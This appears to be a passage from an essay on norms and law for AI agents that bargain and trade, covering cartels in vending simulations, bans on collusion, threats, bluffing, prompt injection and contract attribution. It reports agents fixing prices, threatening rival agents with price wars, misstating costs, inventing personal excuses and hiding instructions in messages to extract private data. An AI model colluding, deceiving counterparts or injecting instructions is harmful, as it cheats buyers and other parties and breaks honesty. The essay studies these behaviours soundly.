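The most detailed record comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which each agent runs a vending machine at the same location as its rivals and can message them. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel there. Claude World, an unofficial site, reports that the model recruited all three of its rivals, including models from Google and OpenAI, and that they agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Futurism reports that the price of water did rise to $3.

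Models differ in how often they start such schemes. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Fable 5 was the only one of three models in the Arena to start price collusion. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many messages to other agents, although Andon Labs found that this did not fully explain the difference.

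Ignorance of the norm doesn't explain these cartels well. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reproduces a passage in which the model considers whether a rival could report it for "collusion". It reasons that the simulation's rules do not forbid price coordination, accepts the proposal, and raises its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products.

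It is unclear how much this predicts about real markets. Vending-Bench's instructions to models have included doing whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, which is more ruthless than what most shopkeepers would ask. Opus 4.8 also wrote about being in a "sim" and consulted the rules as a board game player would. A test may therefore show how an agent would treat real customers, or only how it behaves when it believes that nobody can get hurt (AI Engineer, 2026).

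Agents also break price-fixing agreements they have made. In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs ran a simulated vending competition between Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The models competed for a simulated year and emailed one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three were buying drinks at 1.50 dollars a bottle. In the TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below 2.15 dollars, then cut its own price to 2.14 once the others had agreed. TechRepublic reports that, across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

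This betrayal was good for the buyers. The rule that cartel agreements are void is meant to leave sellers free to betray each other. But relying on betrayal would be rash, since Opus 4.8 reported that its own collusion had "held perfectly" and often threatened a price war against agents that considered abandoning the agreed price.

### Stating a ban and enforcing it

Opus 4.8 found no rule against price coordination in its simulation, so the obvious remedy is to add one. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a market with two firms and two goods. In every round, each firm's agent decides how much of each good to produce, and prices fall as the firms' combined output rises. The agents can't message each other, but they see past quantities, prices and profits. They can collude by dividing the market, so that each firm makes mainly one good and faces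 little competition in it.

The researchers compared each run with what two self-interested firms would produce without colluding, and graded the difference from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). They ran 90 games under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received no rule. In the second, their instructions included a written ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a program monitored public data for signs of collusion and penalised the firms, first with a warning, then with fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and as a last resort with suspension from the market.

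| | No ban | Written ban | Enforced ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade (0–4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that "declarative prohibitions do not reliably bind under optimisation pressure". The written ban's effect varied by model. It lowered the average grade from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used xAI's Grok-4 Fast, but the grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The enforced ban lowered the grade for all six models and pairs of models they tested.

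According to the paper, a ban deters a self-interested firm if the chance of punishment, multiplied by its expected cost, is at least as large as the gain from colluding. Each coffee stall gains 12.5 dollars a day from the cartel, so if an inspector catches it one day in four, the penalty has to cost it at least 50 dollars. This works even if the agent doesn't care about the buyers or the norm.

The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and punished at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. It also told the firms their status in every round and how to recover it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fines. A more serious weakness is that the program looked for high concentration and specialisation, the same two measures that the researchers' grades were based on. Agents that learned to collude just below the program's thresholds would therefore have earned better grades.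 Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds may encourage such gaming.

### Prices that align without an agreement

The firms in that experiment never exchanged a message, and Anthropic's agents matched prices after losing their private channel, so a ban on cartel agreements seems to miss both cases. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that in repeated pricing games, even simple learning programs that cannot communicate have settled on prices above the competitive level. They cite other work suggesting that some of these patterns reflect poor exploration instead of clever coordination, since a program that has not tried enough low prices may never learn that they are profitable. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, reports cartel-like behaviour among trading bots in a Wharton study of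 simulated markets. The buyers lose the same 37.5 dollars whether the stalls conspired, learned to watch each other or reached the high price by accident.

Article 101 of the European treaty also prohibits "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation without reaching a formal agreement. The article voids only agreements and decisions, presumably because a concerted practice involves no contract to void. But a firm is still allowed to adapt to what it sees its rivals do. The US Supreme Court held in 1954 that parallel conduct is not in itself an offence under the Sherman Act.

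American lawyers have argued for decades about whether that gap should exist. Donald Turner wrote in 1962 that a court could not sensibly order a seller to set its prices as if its rivals did not exist. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers who keep prices high by mutual understanding have in effect agreed, and that the law could punish them for it. Turner's objection is weaker for software, because an operator can change what its agent sees or what it maximises, and a regulator can run the agent in a test market. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed prohibiting pricing algorithms with properties that support collusion, whether or not anyone has communicated.

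I think this objection shows that a norm about agreements is incomplete, but not that it is useless. Sellers who can talk can settle on a price in a few messages and divide up the products, while sellers who can't must find a common price by trial and error or by reading a public board. A market for agents therefore needs both a ban on cartel agreements and some check on prices that no agreement explains.

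### Agreements that buyers would welcome

A ban on all coordination between competitors would go too far, because some coordination helps buyers. Suppose the two stalls agree on a standard bag and share a packing machine, which reduces the cost of each bag from 2 dollars to 1. If they still compete on price, the price falls to 1 dollar, customers buy 11 bags, and the buyers' surplus rises from 50 to 60.5 dollars. If they also fix a cartel price, they will charge 6.50 dollars, and the buyers' surplus falls to about 15. The total surplus, including the stalls' profit, is then about 45 dollars, less than the 50 dollars before they cut costs.

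In such cases, the third paragraph of Article 101 exempts an agreement that improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable to it, and competition remains. The standard bag could qualify, but the price floor would not, because the stalls can share a packing machine without it.

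Software agents will often need the useful kind of coordination. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs. An agreement to send fewer requests would have restricted every agent, much as a cartel restricts its members' sales, but it would have helped the users waiting for their jobs. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on good practice, but competing sellers could use the same forum to fix prices.

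A platform also cannot judge an agreement by what the agents call it. One agent in Anthropic's pricing game offered to "coordinate who covers which niches". If two small coffee stalls did this, one might learn to roast dark beans well and the other light, giving buyers a better choice. The same agreement could also give each stall a monopoly. To tell the difference, someone has to find out what happens to the buyers, and the agents may not know or have any reason to ask.

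## What means may an agent use to get a deal?

A coffee order at an ordinary price harms nobody outside the deal. The café still has a legitimate complaint if the roaster's agent won the order by lying about the beans or by threatening to knock the café's website offline.

A promise to bargain fairly would not help, because the roaster's agent could use the same lies and threats to get the café to accept a weak code of conduct. The café needs a rule, in place before the talks, that consent obtained by lies or threats doesn't count.

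### Duress, fraud and misrepresentation

Contract law contains such a rule for people. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a summary of American contract law that courts often follow, lets a party cancel a contract it made under duress or because of a misrepresentation. Duress is an improper threat that leaves the victim no reasonable alternative to agreeing. A misrepresentation is a false assertion, and its victim can cancel if they justifiably relied on it and it was either fraudulent or material. An assertion is fraudulent, roughly, if the speaker knows it is false and means it to bring about the deal, and material if it is likely to lead a reasonable person to agree.

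Such a contract is voidable. Unlike a cartel agreement, which is void, it stands unless the victim cancels it. The victim gets to choose because the rules on duress and fraud are meant to protect the victim, and a café that has caught the roaster lying may still want the coffee.

A threat need not be violent to amount to duress. In *Atlas Express v Kafco* (1989), an English haulier had agreed to carry a small importer's basketware to Woolworths shops. The haulier then found it had priced the job too low, and refused to carry any more unless the importer agreed to a much higher minimum charge. The importer depended on the Woolworths contract and could not find another haulier in time, so it agreed. The court held that this was economic duress and that the importer did not owe the extra money.

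Language-model agents can also misrepresent things without apparently planning to gain from it. In Anthropic's Project Deal, two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. One agent explained its slow reply by writing that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing a person chatting online. Nobody lost anything, but an agent could just as easily invent the roast date of a batch of beans. The café could then cancel its purchase of the beans without showing that the agent meant to deceive it, because the date is material.

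### What a threat is worth

Suppose a large order of coffee is worth 1,000 dollars to the café and costs the roaster 600, and neither has anyone else to trade with. Any price between 600 and 1,000 leaves both better off than no deal. Economists often use the Nash bargaining solution to pick one price in such a range. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) illustrates it with a bag of rice that the buyer could get elsewhere for 2 dollars and the seller could sell elsewhere for 1 dollar, which gives a price of 1.50 dollars.

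To find it, take what each side gains over its disagreement point, multiply the two gains, and choose the price that makes the product largest. Nash showed that this is the only method that meets four conditions:

- Parties in identical positions gain equally.
- No other outcome would make one party better off without making the other worse off.
- The units in which each party measures its gains make no difference.
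- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway makes no difference either.

At a price of *p* dollars, the café gains 1,000 − *p* and the roaster gains *p* − 600. The product (1,000 − *p*)(*p* − 600) is largest at 800 dollars, where each side gains 200.

Now suppose that the roaster's agent can do 300 dollars of damage to the café's systems, at no cost to itself, and will do it if the talks fail. The café's disagreement point falls from 0 to −300. Any given price now leaves the café 300 dollars further above its disagreement point, so the product becomes (1,300 − *p*)(*p* − 600), which is largest at 950 dollars. The roaster now gains 350 dollars from the trade and the café gains 50, although the coffee is the same and the roaster's agent never carries out the threat.

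In general, every dollar of threatened damage adds 50 cents to the price. A threat to do 500 dollars of damage would raise the price to 1,050 dollars, which is more than the coffee is worth to the café. Half of what it would cost the roaster to carry out the threat comes off the price, so a threat raises the price only when it would hurt the café more than the roaster. The threat also works only if the café believes it. When Nash added threats to his theory in 1953, he assumed that each side had to carry out its threat if the talks failed. A person might back down at that point, but an owner can program an agent to carry out the threat.

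The café might offer to pay the roaster to give up the threat before they discuss the price of coffee. Without the threat, the price would fall from 950 dollars to 800, so the roaster would want at least 150 to give it up, and the café would pay at most 150. The café would still spend 950 in all, because bargaining over fair means would only move the cost of the threat into a separate payment.

If the café can also do 300 dollars of damage, the two threats cancel out and the price returns to 800. But being able to make threats usually costs something. The table shows what each side gains if whoever wants that ability must spend 100 dollars on it before the talks begin.

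| | Roaster cannot threaten | Roaster can threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Café cannot threaten | café 200, roaster 200 | café 50, roaster 250 |
| Café can threaten | café 250, roaster 50 | café 100, roaster 100 |

Each side does better by spending resources on a threat, whatever the other does, but when both do so, they end up with half of what they could have had together. Here both would gladly sign a pact to do without threats. The pact would need a norm that makes it binding and a way for each side to check whether the other was secretly keeping the means to do damage. If only one side could do damage, it would again want compensation for signing.

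We can't tell from the arithmetic which threats are unfair. Suppose the roaster makes no threat, but the café has an honest offer from another supplier at 700 dollars. The café's disagreement point is now a gain of 300, and the Nash price falls from 800 to 650. The roaster's threat to wreck the café's systems changed the price by the same 150 dollars. Most people would think the use of the offer fair and the threat unfair, so a norm from outside the calculation has to determine what may count in the disagreement point.

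### Telling a threat from an offer

When the roaster refuses to sell for less than 800 dollars, it also makes the café worse off than it would like to be. In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed comparing what someone says he will do with the normal and expected course of events. You have received a threat if refusing would leave you worse off than that baseline, and an offer if accepting would leave you better off. A café with no contract can normally expect no coffee, so "800 or nothing" is an offer. It can expect its website to stay up, so "950 or I take your website down" is a threat.

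"Expected" can mean what is likely to happen or what ought to happen, and Nozick saw that these can differ. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes not to beat him if he does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, because the slave can escape a beating, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should be beating him. Nozick suggested using the baseline that the recipient would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat.

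Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) relied more firmly on the moral baseline. In his view, if you find a man drowning and demand 10,000 dollars to pull him out, you are threatening him only if you already had a duty to rescue him. This account fits the English haulier well. A haulier with no contract could have asked any price, but this one already owed the importer its deliveries, so refusing to make them would have left the importer with less than it had a right to.

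A critic can object that this is circular, because it calls a proposal coercive when it threatens a wrong and then calls the proposal wrong because it is coercive. But the rights in the baseline don't have to come from a theory of coercion. The café has a right not to have its systems broken into even when no one is bargaining. This reply works only if such rights are in place before the bargaining starts, and two agents that disagree about them will also disagree about what counts as a threat. For example, a roaster that has delivered every Monday for ten years without a written contract might refuse to come in the week of the town festival for less than 950 dollars. The café may consider this a threat while the roaster considers it an offer.

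Some threats are troubling even though the threatened act is allowed. Suppose the café, which may post an honest bad review of the roaster, has its agent offer to keep quiet in return for 300 dollars off. The roaster has no right to the café's silence, so on a simple reading of the moral baseline this is an offer rather than a threat, yet it looks a lot like blackmail. Under the *Restatement*, a threat is improper if the terms of the resulting deal are unfair and the threatened act would harm the recipient without significantly benefiting the person making the threat. That rule would also cover the roaster's 300 dollars of damage, even in a market with no rule against that kind of damage.

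A threat can also be fair in itself and still serve a bad deal. Claude Opus 4.8 held a cartel together by threatening its simulated rivals with a price war. Competitors are supposed to compete on price, so the objection is to the cartel rather than the threat.

### Bluffing

People who negotiate for a living don't follow a simple ban on every false or misleading statement. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to someone outside the lawyer-client relationship. But Comment 2 to the rule says that, by the accepted conventions of negotiation, some statements ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact, such as estimates of price or value and statements about what settlement a party intends to accept.

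A lawyer for the café could therefore say "my client won't go above 850" even if the client would go to 1,000. She couldn't say that another supplier had quoted 780 if none had, because that is a fact about the world. Courts have drawn a similar line for ordinary sellers. In *Kabatchnick v Hanover-Elm Building Corporation* (1952), the highest court of Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord for allegedly inventing a rival offer to get a higher rent.

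Comment 2 also lists the existence of an undisclosed principal, unless keeping it secret would amount to fraud. Such secrecy does little harm between lawyers, because the lawyer has a name and a licence to lose. A software agent may have neither, and if it also conceals whom it acts for, its counterpart may have nobody to complain to if the beans don't arrive.

The best-known defence of bluffing is Albert Carr's *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968. Carr compared business to poker. Nobody thinks worse of a poker player for pretending to hold a better hand, because every player knows that bluffing is part of the game, but hiding an ace up one's sleeve is still cheating. Carr thought that business also has its own rules, and that an executive who follows them and the law may bluff without being a dishonest person in private life.

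Thomas Carson replied in *Second Thoughts about Bluffing* (1993) that bluffing isn't justified just because it is common. He argued that misstating your negotiating position is usually permissible if you have good reason to think that the other side is misstating its own, and usually wrong if you don't. A professional buyer facing a professional seller normally has such a reason, but a dealer doesn't when a nervous first-time customer tells him exactly what she can afford. The comparison with poker doesn't excuse him, because she doesn't know that bluffing is part of the negotiation.

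Carson's condition is hard for AI agents to satisfy. Two agents that have just met may run on different models with different habits, and the owner of one may have told it to be candid. The owners may not know that any bluffing is going on. A shared convention would settle whether a false claim such as "my limit is 850" is a lie. If every agent in a market treats the claim as an opening move, it misleads nobody, but if every agent treats it as a sincere report, it is a lie. Without a shared convention, an agent that makes the claim as an opening move may mislead a counterpart that takes it as a sincere report.

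Extravagant language needn't deceive anyone if its audience can tell it is an act. One participant in Project Deal asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and the agent begged for a bicycle that would turn everything around for a poor, tired cowboy. It got a broken folding bike for 65 dollars, down from the 75 dollars the seller's agent had asked for. If the agent had also lied about a sick child in the same message, it might have got a lower price, but the seller's agent would have had no way to tell that the child was part of the act.

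There is also an economic case against bluffing. If the roaster believes that the café's limit is 800 dollars, the even split falls from 800 to 700. If the café believes that the roaster's cost is 800, the split rises to 900, so both have a reason to bluff. But if the café insists that it can't go above 750, the roaster insists that it can't go below 850, and neither gives way, there is no deal and they lose the 400 dollars they could have shared. A convention that permits bluffing will therefore prevent some good trades, even where it is fair to everyone.

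### What agents claim about their limits

Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured how honestly language-model agents bargain. The agents traded ten cheap goods, such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. In each trial, a program drew the seller's lowest acceptable price and a higher maximum for the buyer, so both could always gain from a deal. For up to six rounds, the agents each sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. In some trials both agents knew both limits, in others only one did, and in the rest each knew only its own. Each of five models played 320 trials against a copy of itself.

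Another model, GPT-5.2, then read the transcripts and rated the honesty of informed agents from 0 to 4. An outright lie scored 0, a misleading but technically true statement scored 1, and withholding information without lying scored 2. When one side knew both limits and the other didn't, the informed side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called $1.95 a fair price when it could have accepted $1.29. In another, a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 misstated its costs twice and claimed its lowest price was about a dollar higher than it really was.

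The scores are not a rate of fraud, because the judge rated what agents claimed about their own limits, and Comment 2 allows a lawyer to bluff about much of that. Opus 4.7's statements about its costs are harder to excuse, since a cost is a fact. The judge, GPT-5.2, was also one of the five models rated. Miceli-Barone and colleagues treat "lying" as a metaphor and do not attribute real intentions to the agents.

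The misleading statements brought the informed agent little benefit, so an owner would have lost little by asking for an honest agent. Theory predicts that the side that knows both limits will take most of the gain, but the uninformed side took between 58 and 70 per cent of it, with every model and in both roles. The researchers' explanation is that the informed agent drifted towards the uninformed agent's ambitious opening price, and its claims were not convincing enough to pull the price back.

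That changed when the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to get better deals. They rewarded it only for its own share of the gain, never for deceiving anyone. A trained seller facing an untrained buyer raised the price by 35 or 47 per cent of the available gain, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by as much as 0.72. With the second method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average. Trained buyers pushed prices down by about 45 per cent of the gain and also became less honest.

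When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, it did not learn to split the gain. Prices shifted in the seller's favour, the agents closed fewer deals, and in some conditions their combined gain fell by up to 14 per cent of what was available. The wording of the messages often stayed as bland as before training, while the prices in them moved past the other side's limit. A rule against false statements would cover little of this behaviour, because an agent can demand too much without saying anything false.

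These were single encounters over a few dollars, with no reputation at stake, and the researchers trained one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. A firm that trains its own negotiator would probably still reward it for profit, as the researchers did.

### Instructions hidden in a message

Some tactics work only on software. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and its counterpart's messages as text, and can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection means giving a model text meant to make it follow an outsider's instructions as if they came from someone it should obey.

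Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and their colleagues saw prompt injection used in an international competition at MIT, in which AI agents negotiated deals such as job contracts and leases. They analysed more than 180,000 negotiations. The French technology site Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages that led its opponents to reveal private information. MIT Sloan's account of the findings, *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, also describes prompt injection as potentially highly effective between AI agents.

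If the café's agent revealed its 1,000-dollar limit in this way, the roaster would have information it could otherwise have got only by breaking into the café's files, so the natural comparison is with theft. The message isn't a bluff, because it doesn't work by making the café believe something about the roaster's position. It isn't duress either, because the café's agent isn't choosing the lesser of two evils.

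An injected instruction to accept a price of 990 is worse than ordinary fraud, in which the victim still decides to sign, though for a bad reason. Here the outsider in effect makes the decision, as if the roaster had grabbed the café owner's hand and moved the pen. The *Restatement* treats a signature obtained by physical force as no agreement, and a market for agents could treat an injected acceptance the same way. The café would then not have to cancel a contract, because none would have been formed.

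It may be hard to say where persuasion ends, because every message in a negotiation is meant to influence the agent that reads it. One possible test is whether the message gives the agent a reason it could repeat to its owner. "These beans won a prize" passes if it is true, but a message disguised as an order from the owner fails. Flattery falls somewhere in between. An owner should protect her agent against known tricks, but failing to do so does not entitle the roaster to her secrets.

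The competition also gave owners a reason to prefer decent methods. According to MIT Sloan, warm and empathetic agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones. This is a correlation, and the people who entered warm agents may also have been better at designing negotiators in other ways. A warm agent can still deceive, for example by misstating its costs.

### When one agent is simply better

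Suppose that neither side lies, threatens or injects anything, but the roaster's agent runs on a much stronger model. Anthropic secretly tested such a mismatch during Project Deal, in which the 69 employees' agents traded in four parallel markets. Two markets, including the one that produced the 186 real deals, used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

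Participants in the mixed markets completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. For 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. The median price in the experiment was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

People with weaker agents don't seem to have noticed the disadvantage. On a fairness scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that chance could easily produce. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or at what price, once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

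Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the comparison with books. Employees in six offices (201 people, according to Clubic) each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded for them. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half also had to make sure everyone went home with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones.

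Ruthlessness raised an agent's score by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while using Opus instead of Haiku raised it by 0.12, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report. This doesn't contradict the MIT result, since an agent can pursue its owner's interest ruthlessly in a friendly tone. Clubic reports that the score is based on Claude's ranking of the books, and Anthropic found that an agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on only 61 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. So Opus was better at getting what the agent thought its owner wanted, which was not always what the owner did want.

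One answer to whether a better agent is an unfair means is that it is only an unequal starting point. People have always been able to hire a better lawyer, and courts don't cancel a sale because the seller haggled well. The stronger agent does nothing to its counterpart that the counterpart couldn't do in return. Skill also does less harm to the loser than a threat can. In the example with the 400-dollar gain, a skilled agent for the roaster might raise the price from 800 to 900 or even 990 dollars, but the café would still gain by trading. A large enough threat would make the café pay more than the coffee is worth. Vaccaro points out that weaker bargainers may even be better off than before, because people who could never afford a human negotiator can now have an agent.

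The other answer is that a gap in ability can become unfair when the loser can't see it or do anything about it. Someone who faces a famous lawyer knows it and can be careful. But Project Deal's participants didn't know which model represented them, and they judged good and bad deals equally fair. Vaccaro warns that if the strongest agents go first to those who can pay most, the gap will add to advantages that people already have. The limit on what skill can do also holds only for an agent that stays within its owner's limit. The untrained buyers in *Used Car Salesbots?* often exceeded theirs and lost money to a seller that had made no threat.

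The first answer is the better general rule. A court or platform that canceled deals because one side had the better model would have to decide how much better is too much, and owners would have less reason to improve their agents. But the rule depends on owners knowing roughly how capable their agents are, and on agents being unable to spend more than their mandates allow, however persuasive the other side is. Bargaining doesn't guarantee either condition. The café's owner can meet the second by setting her 1,000-dollar limit in the payment system, outside the model's control.

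The first is harder for her to arrange alone. Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers compare agents with American stockbrokers, who must pass a licensing exam and seek the best available price for their clients. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood the person it represents. The Haiku users would have learned something from such a certificate that they did not learn from their deals.

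## Who answers when a deal between agents causes harm?

A certified agent can still buy goods that harm people. Suppose the café's agent and the roaster's agent bargain honestly over 40 kilograms of coffee, but the beans are mouldy and the café's customers end up with 10,000 dollars in medical bills. Nobody at either firm read the order before the beans arrived.

Someone first has to establish whether the café and the roaster made this deal, since only their software took part in it. Lawyers call this attribution, which means linking what a system did to a person or firm. The café and the roaster then have to divide the loss, and the customers have to find out whom they can claim from.

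The two firms can negotiate almost any division of the loss between themselves, but they can't negotiate away what they owe the customers, who had no part in the deal. They can make some agreements about attribution, but another rule must first attribute those agreements to them.

### Whose acceptance it was

American law dealt with attribution long before language models. In 1999 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a template that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract between their users even if no human knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. The official comments class an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, so whoever uses it answers for the results. The intention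 that a contract normally requires comes from how people program and use the machine.

A tool can bind its owner in cases where an employee would not bind an employer. If a café employee orders 400 kilograms of coffee without permission, the café normally owes for it only if it gave the employee that authority or led the roaster to think it had. A tool has no authority to exceed, so if the owner told her agent to spend at most 850 dollars and it agreed to 900, on this view she has bought coffee for 900, unless another rule, such as the law of mistake, helps her. The commissioners saw that their view of agents as tools might become outdated. Their comments mention software that could one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left the courts to adapt the definition.

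The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025) takes a similar approach. The United Nations commission on trade law adopted it in 2024 for countries to copy into their own law. Under the model law, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. When several firms are involved, a court can identify the user by asking who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

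That rule applies only if the parties to a contract haven't agreed on their own procedure for attribution, which Article 7 lets them do directly or by accepting a platform's rules. The café and the roaster could agree, for example, that an order counts as the café's only if it carries a code from the owner's phone. But if the café's agent accepted the procedure, another rule must first attribute that acceptance to the café. The two firms also can't use a procedure to make the laundry next door the buyer, because Article 7 lets parties settle attribution only between themselves.

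### Four hundred kilograms instead of forty

The café may be able to cancel an order even if the order counts as its own act. Suppose the owner orders directly from the roaster's agent and types 400 instead of 40. Under section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, she can undo the order if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also tell the roaster promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the beans, and not have used any of them.

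The roaster can't exclude this rule in its terms of sale. The commissioners reasoned that a seller can easily protect itself with a screen that shows the buyer her order and asks her to confirm it, so it doesn't need a contract term that makes her bear the cost of the mistake.

The rule covers only human errors. If the café's agent turns 40 into 400, section 10 leaves the dispute to the ordinary law of mistake and whatever the parties' contract provides. The parties can't contract out of this provision either, but it doesn't give the café an automatic right to cancel.

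UNCITRAL's model law has an optional article for this situation. The roaster can't rely on the order if the café could not reasonably have expected it and the roaster knew, or should have known, that the café did not expect it. A roaster that has delivered 40 kilograms every Monday for a year should probably notice the extra zero, while one that has never dealt with the café may have no reason to. The article covers programming errors, outside interference, and agents that work as designed but still do something surprising. Unlike the American rule on typing errors, it applies only if the parties haven't agreed otherwise, because UNCITRAL generally prefers to let businesses allocate such risks themselves.

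### Whose knowledge counts

It is hard to decide what a firm "should have known" about a deal that nobody was watching. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also the main trader on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which then lost access to outside prices and stopped posting normal offers. B2C2, another trader, had programmed a fallback for an empty market. When its software had too few offers to calculate a price, it offered to sell ether for 10 bitcoins each, about 250 times the market rate.

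Meanwhile, Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. In 13 trades the customers paid about 3,092 bitcoins for ether worth about 12. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake. Courts will sometimes undo a contract when one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant per piece, and an English court refused to let the buyer hold them to it. In the Singapore case, however, no human on either side knew about the trades as they happened.

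The majority therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer, its director Maxime Boonen, had known. Both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so their behaviour could be traced to their programmers' decisions. The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept 10 bitcoins, and whether he wrote the program to exploit that. He had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and had not ruled out that someone might accept it for a reason other than a mistake, so the majority let the trades stand. It added that a programmer's later knowledge would also count if he learned of a mistake before the contract was formed and left the program running to profit from it.

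In dissent, Jonathan Mance asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades. B2C2 drew its own conclusion the next morning, when it emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and thought that people who use them have not agreed to accept whatever an obvious malfunction produces.

The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, and the trial judge had expected the law to develop for computers that might be said to have minds of their own. The majority's test would fit a language-model agent badly, because nobody programs the price that such an agent accepts. The company that trained the model doesn't know about the café, and the owner may have typed only two lines of instructions. A court that examined what either of them knew would seldom find any relevant knowledge, so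 a firm could profit from its counterpart's obvious errors by leaving the bargaining to a model.

Mance's test closes that gap but makes contracts less certain, because a trader with a very good bargain might have to wait for a court to decide whether it was too good. Language models also leave written evidence of a kind that B2C2's software did not. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, wrote about "collusion" before it joined a simulated cartel. If the roaster's agent writes "they have misplaced a decimal point, accept quickly", a court that regards the agent as a tool will have to decide whether those words count as the roaster's knowledge.

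### Dividing the loss by contract

Quoine could have avoided much of this dispute with a clear clause on cancelling trades. It stated on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found that no term of its contracts gave it that right.

The café and the roaster are free to write such a clause and to decide who bears the cost of customers' claims. Suppose claims average 50 dollars per order. The roaster might charge 825 dollars and promise to reimburse the café for any claims, or charge 775 dollars and have the café reimburse it instead. On average, neither arrangement favours either side, but the choice affects how careful each side is. The roaster can test its beans for mould much more easily than the café can, so if the café takes on the whole risk, it should also make the roaster promise to test.

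Businesses may soon have standard wording for such choices. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of terms for firms that use automated systems, but the European Law Institute has not yet adopted it.

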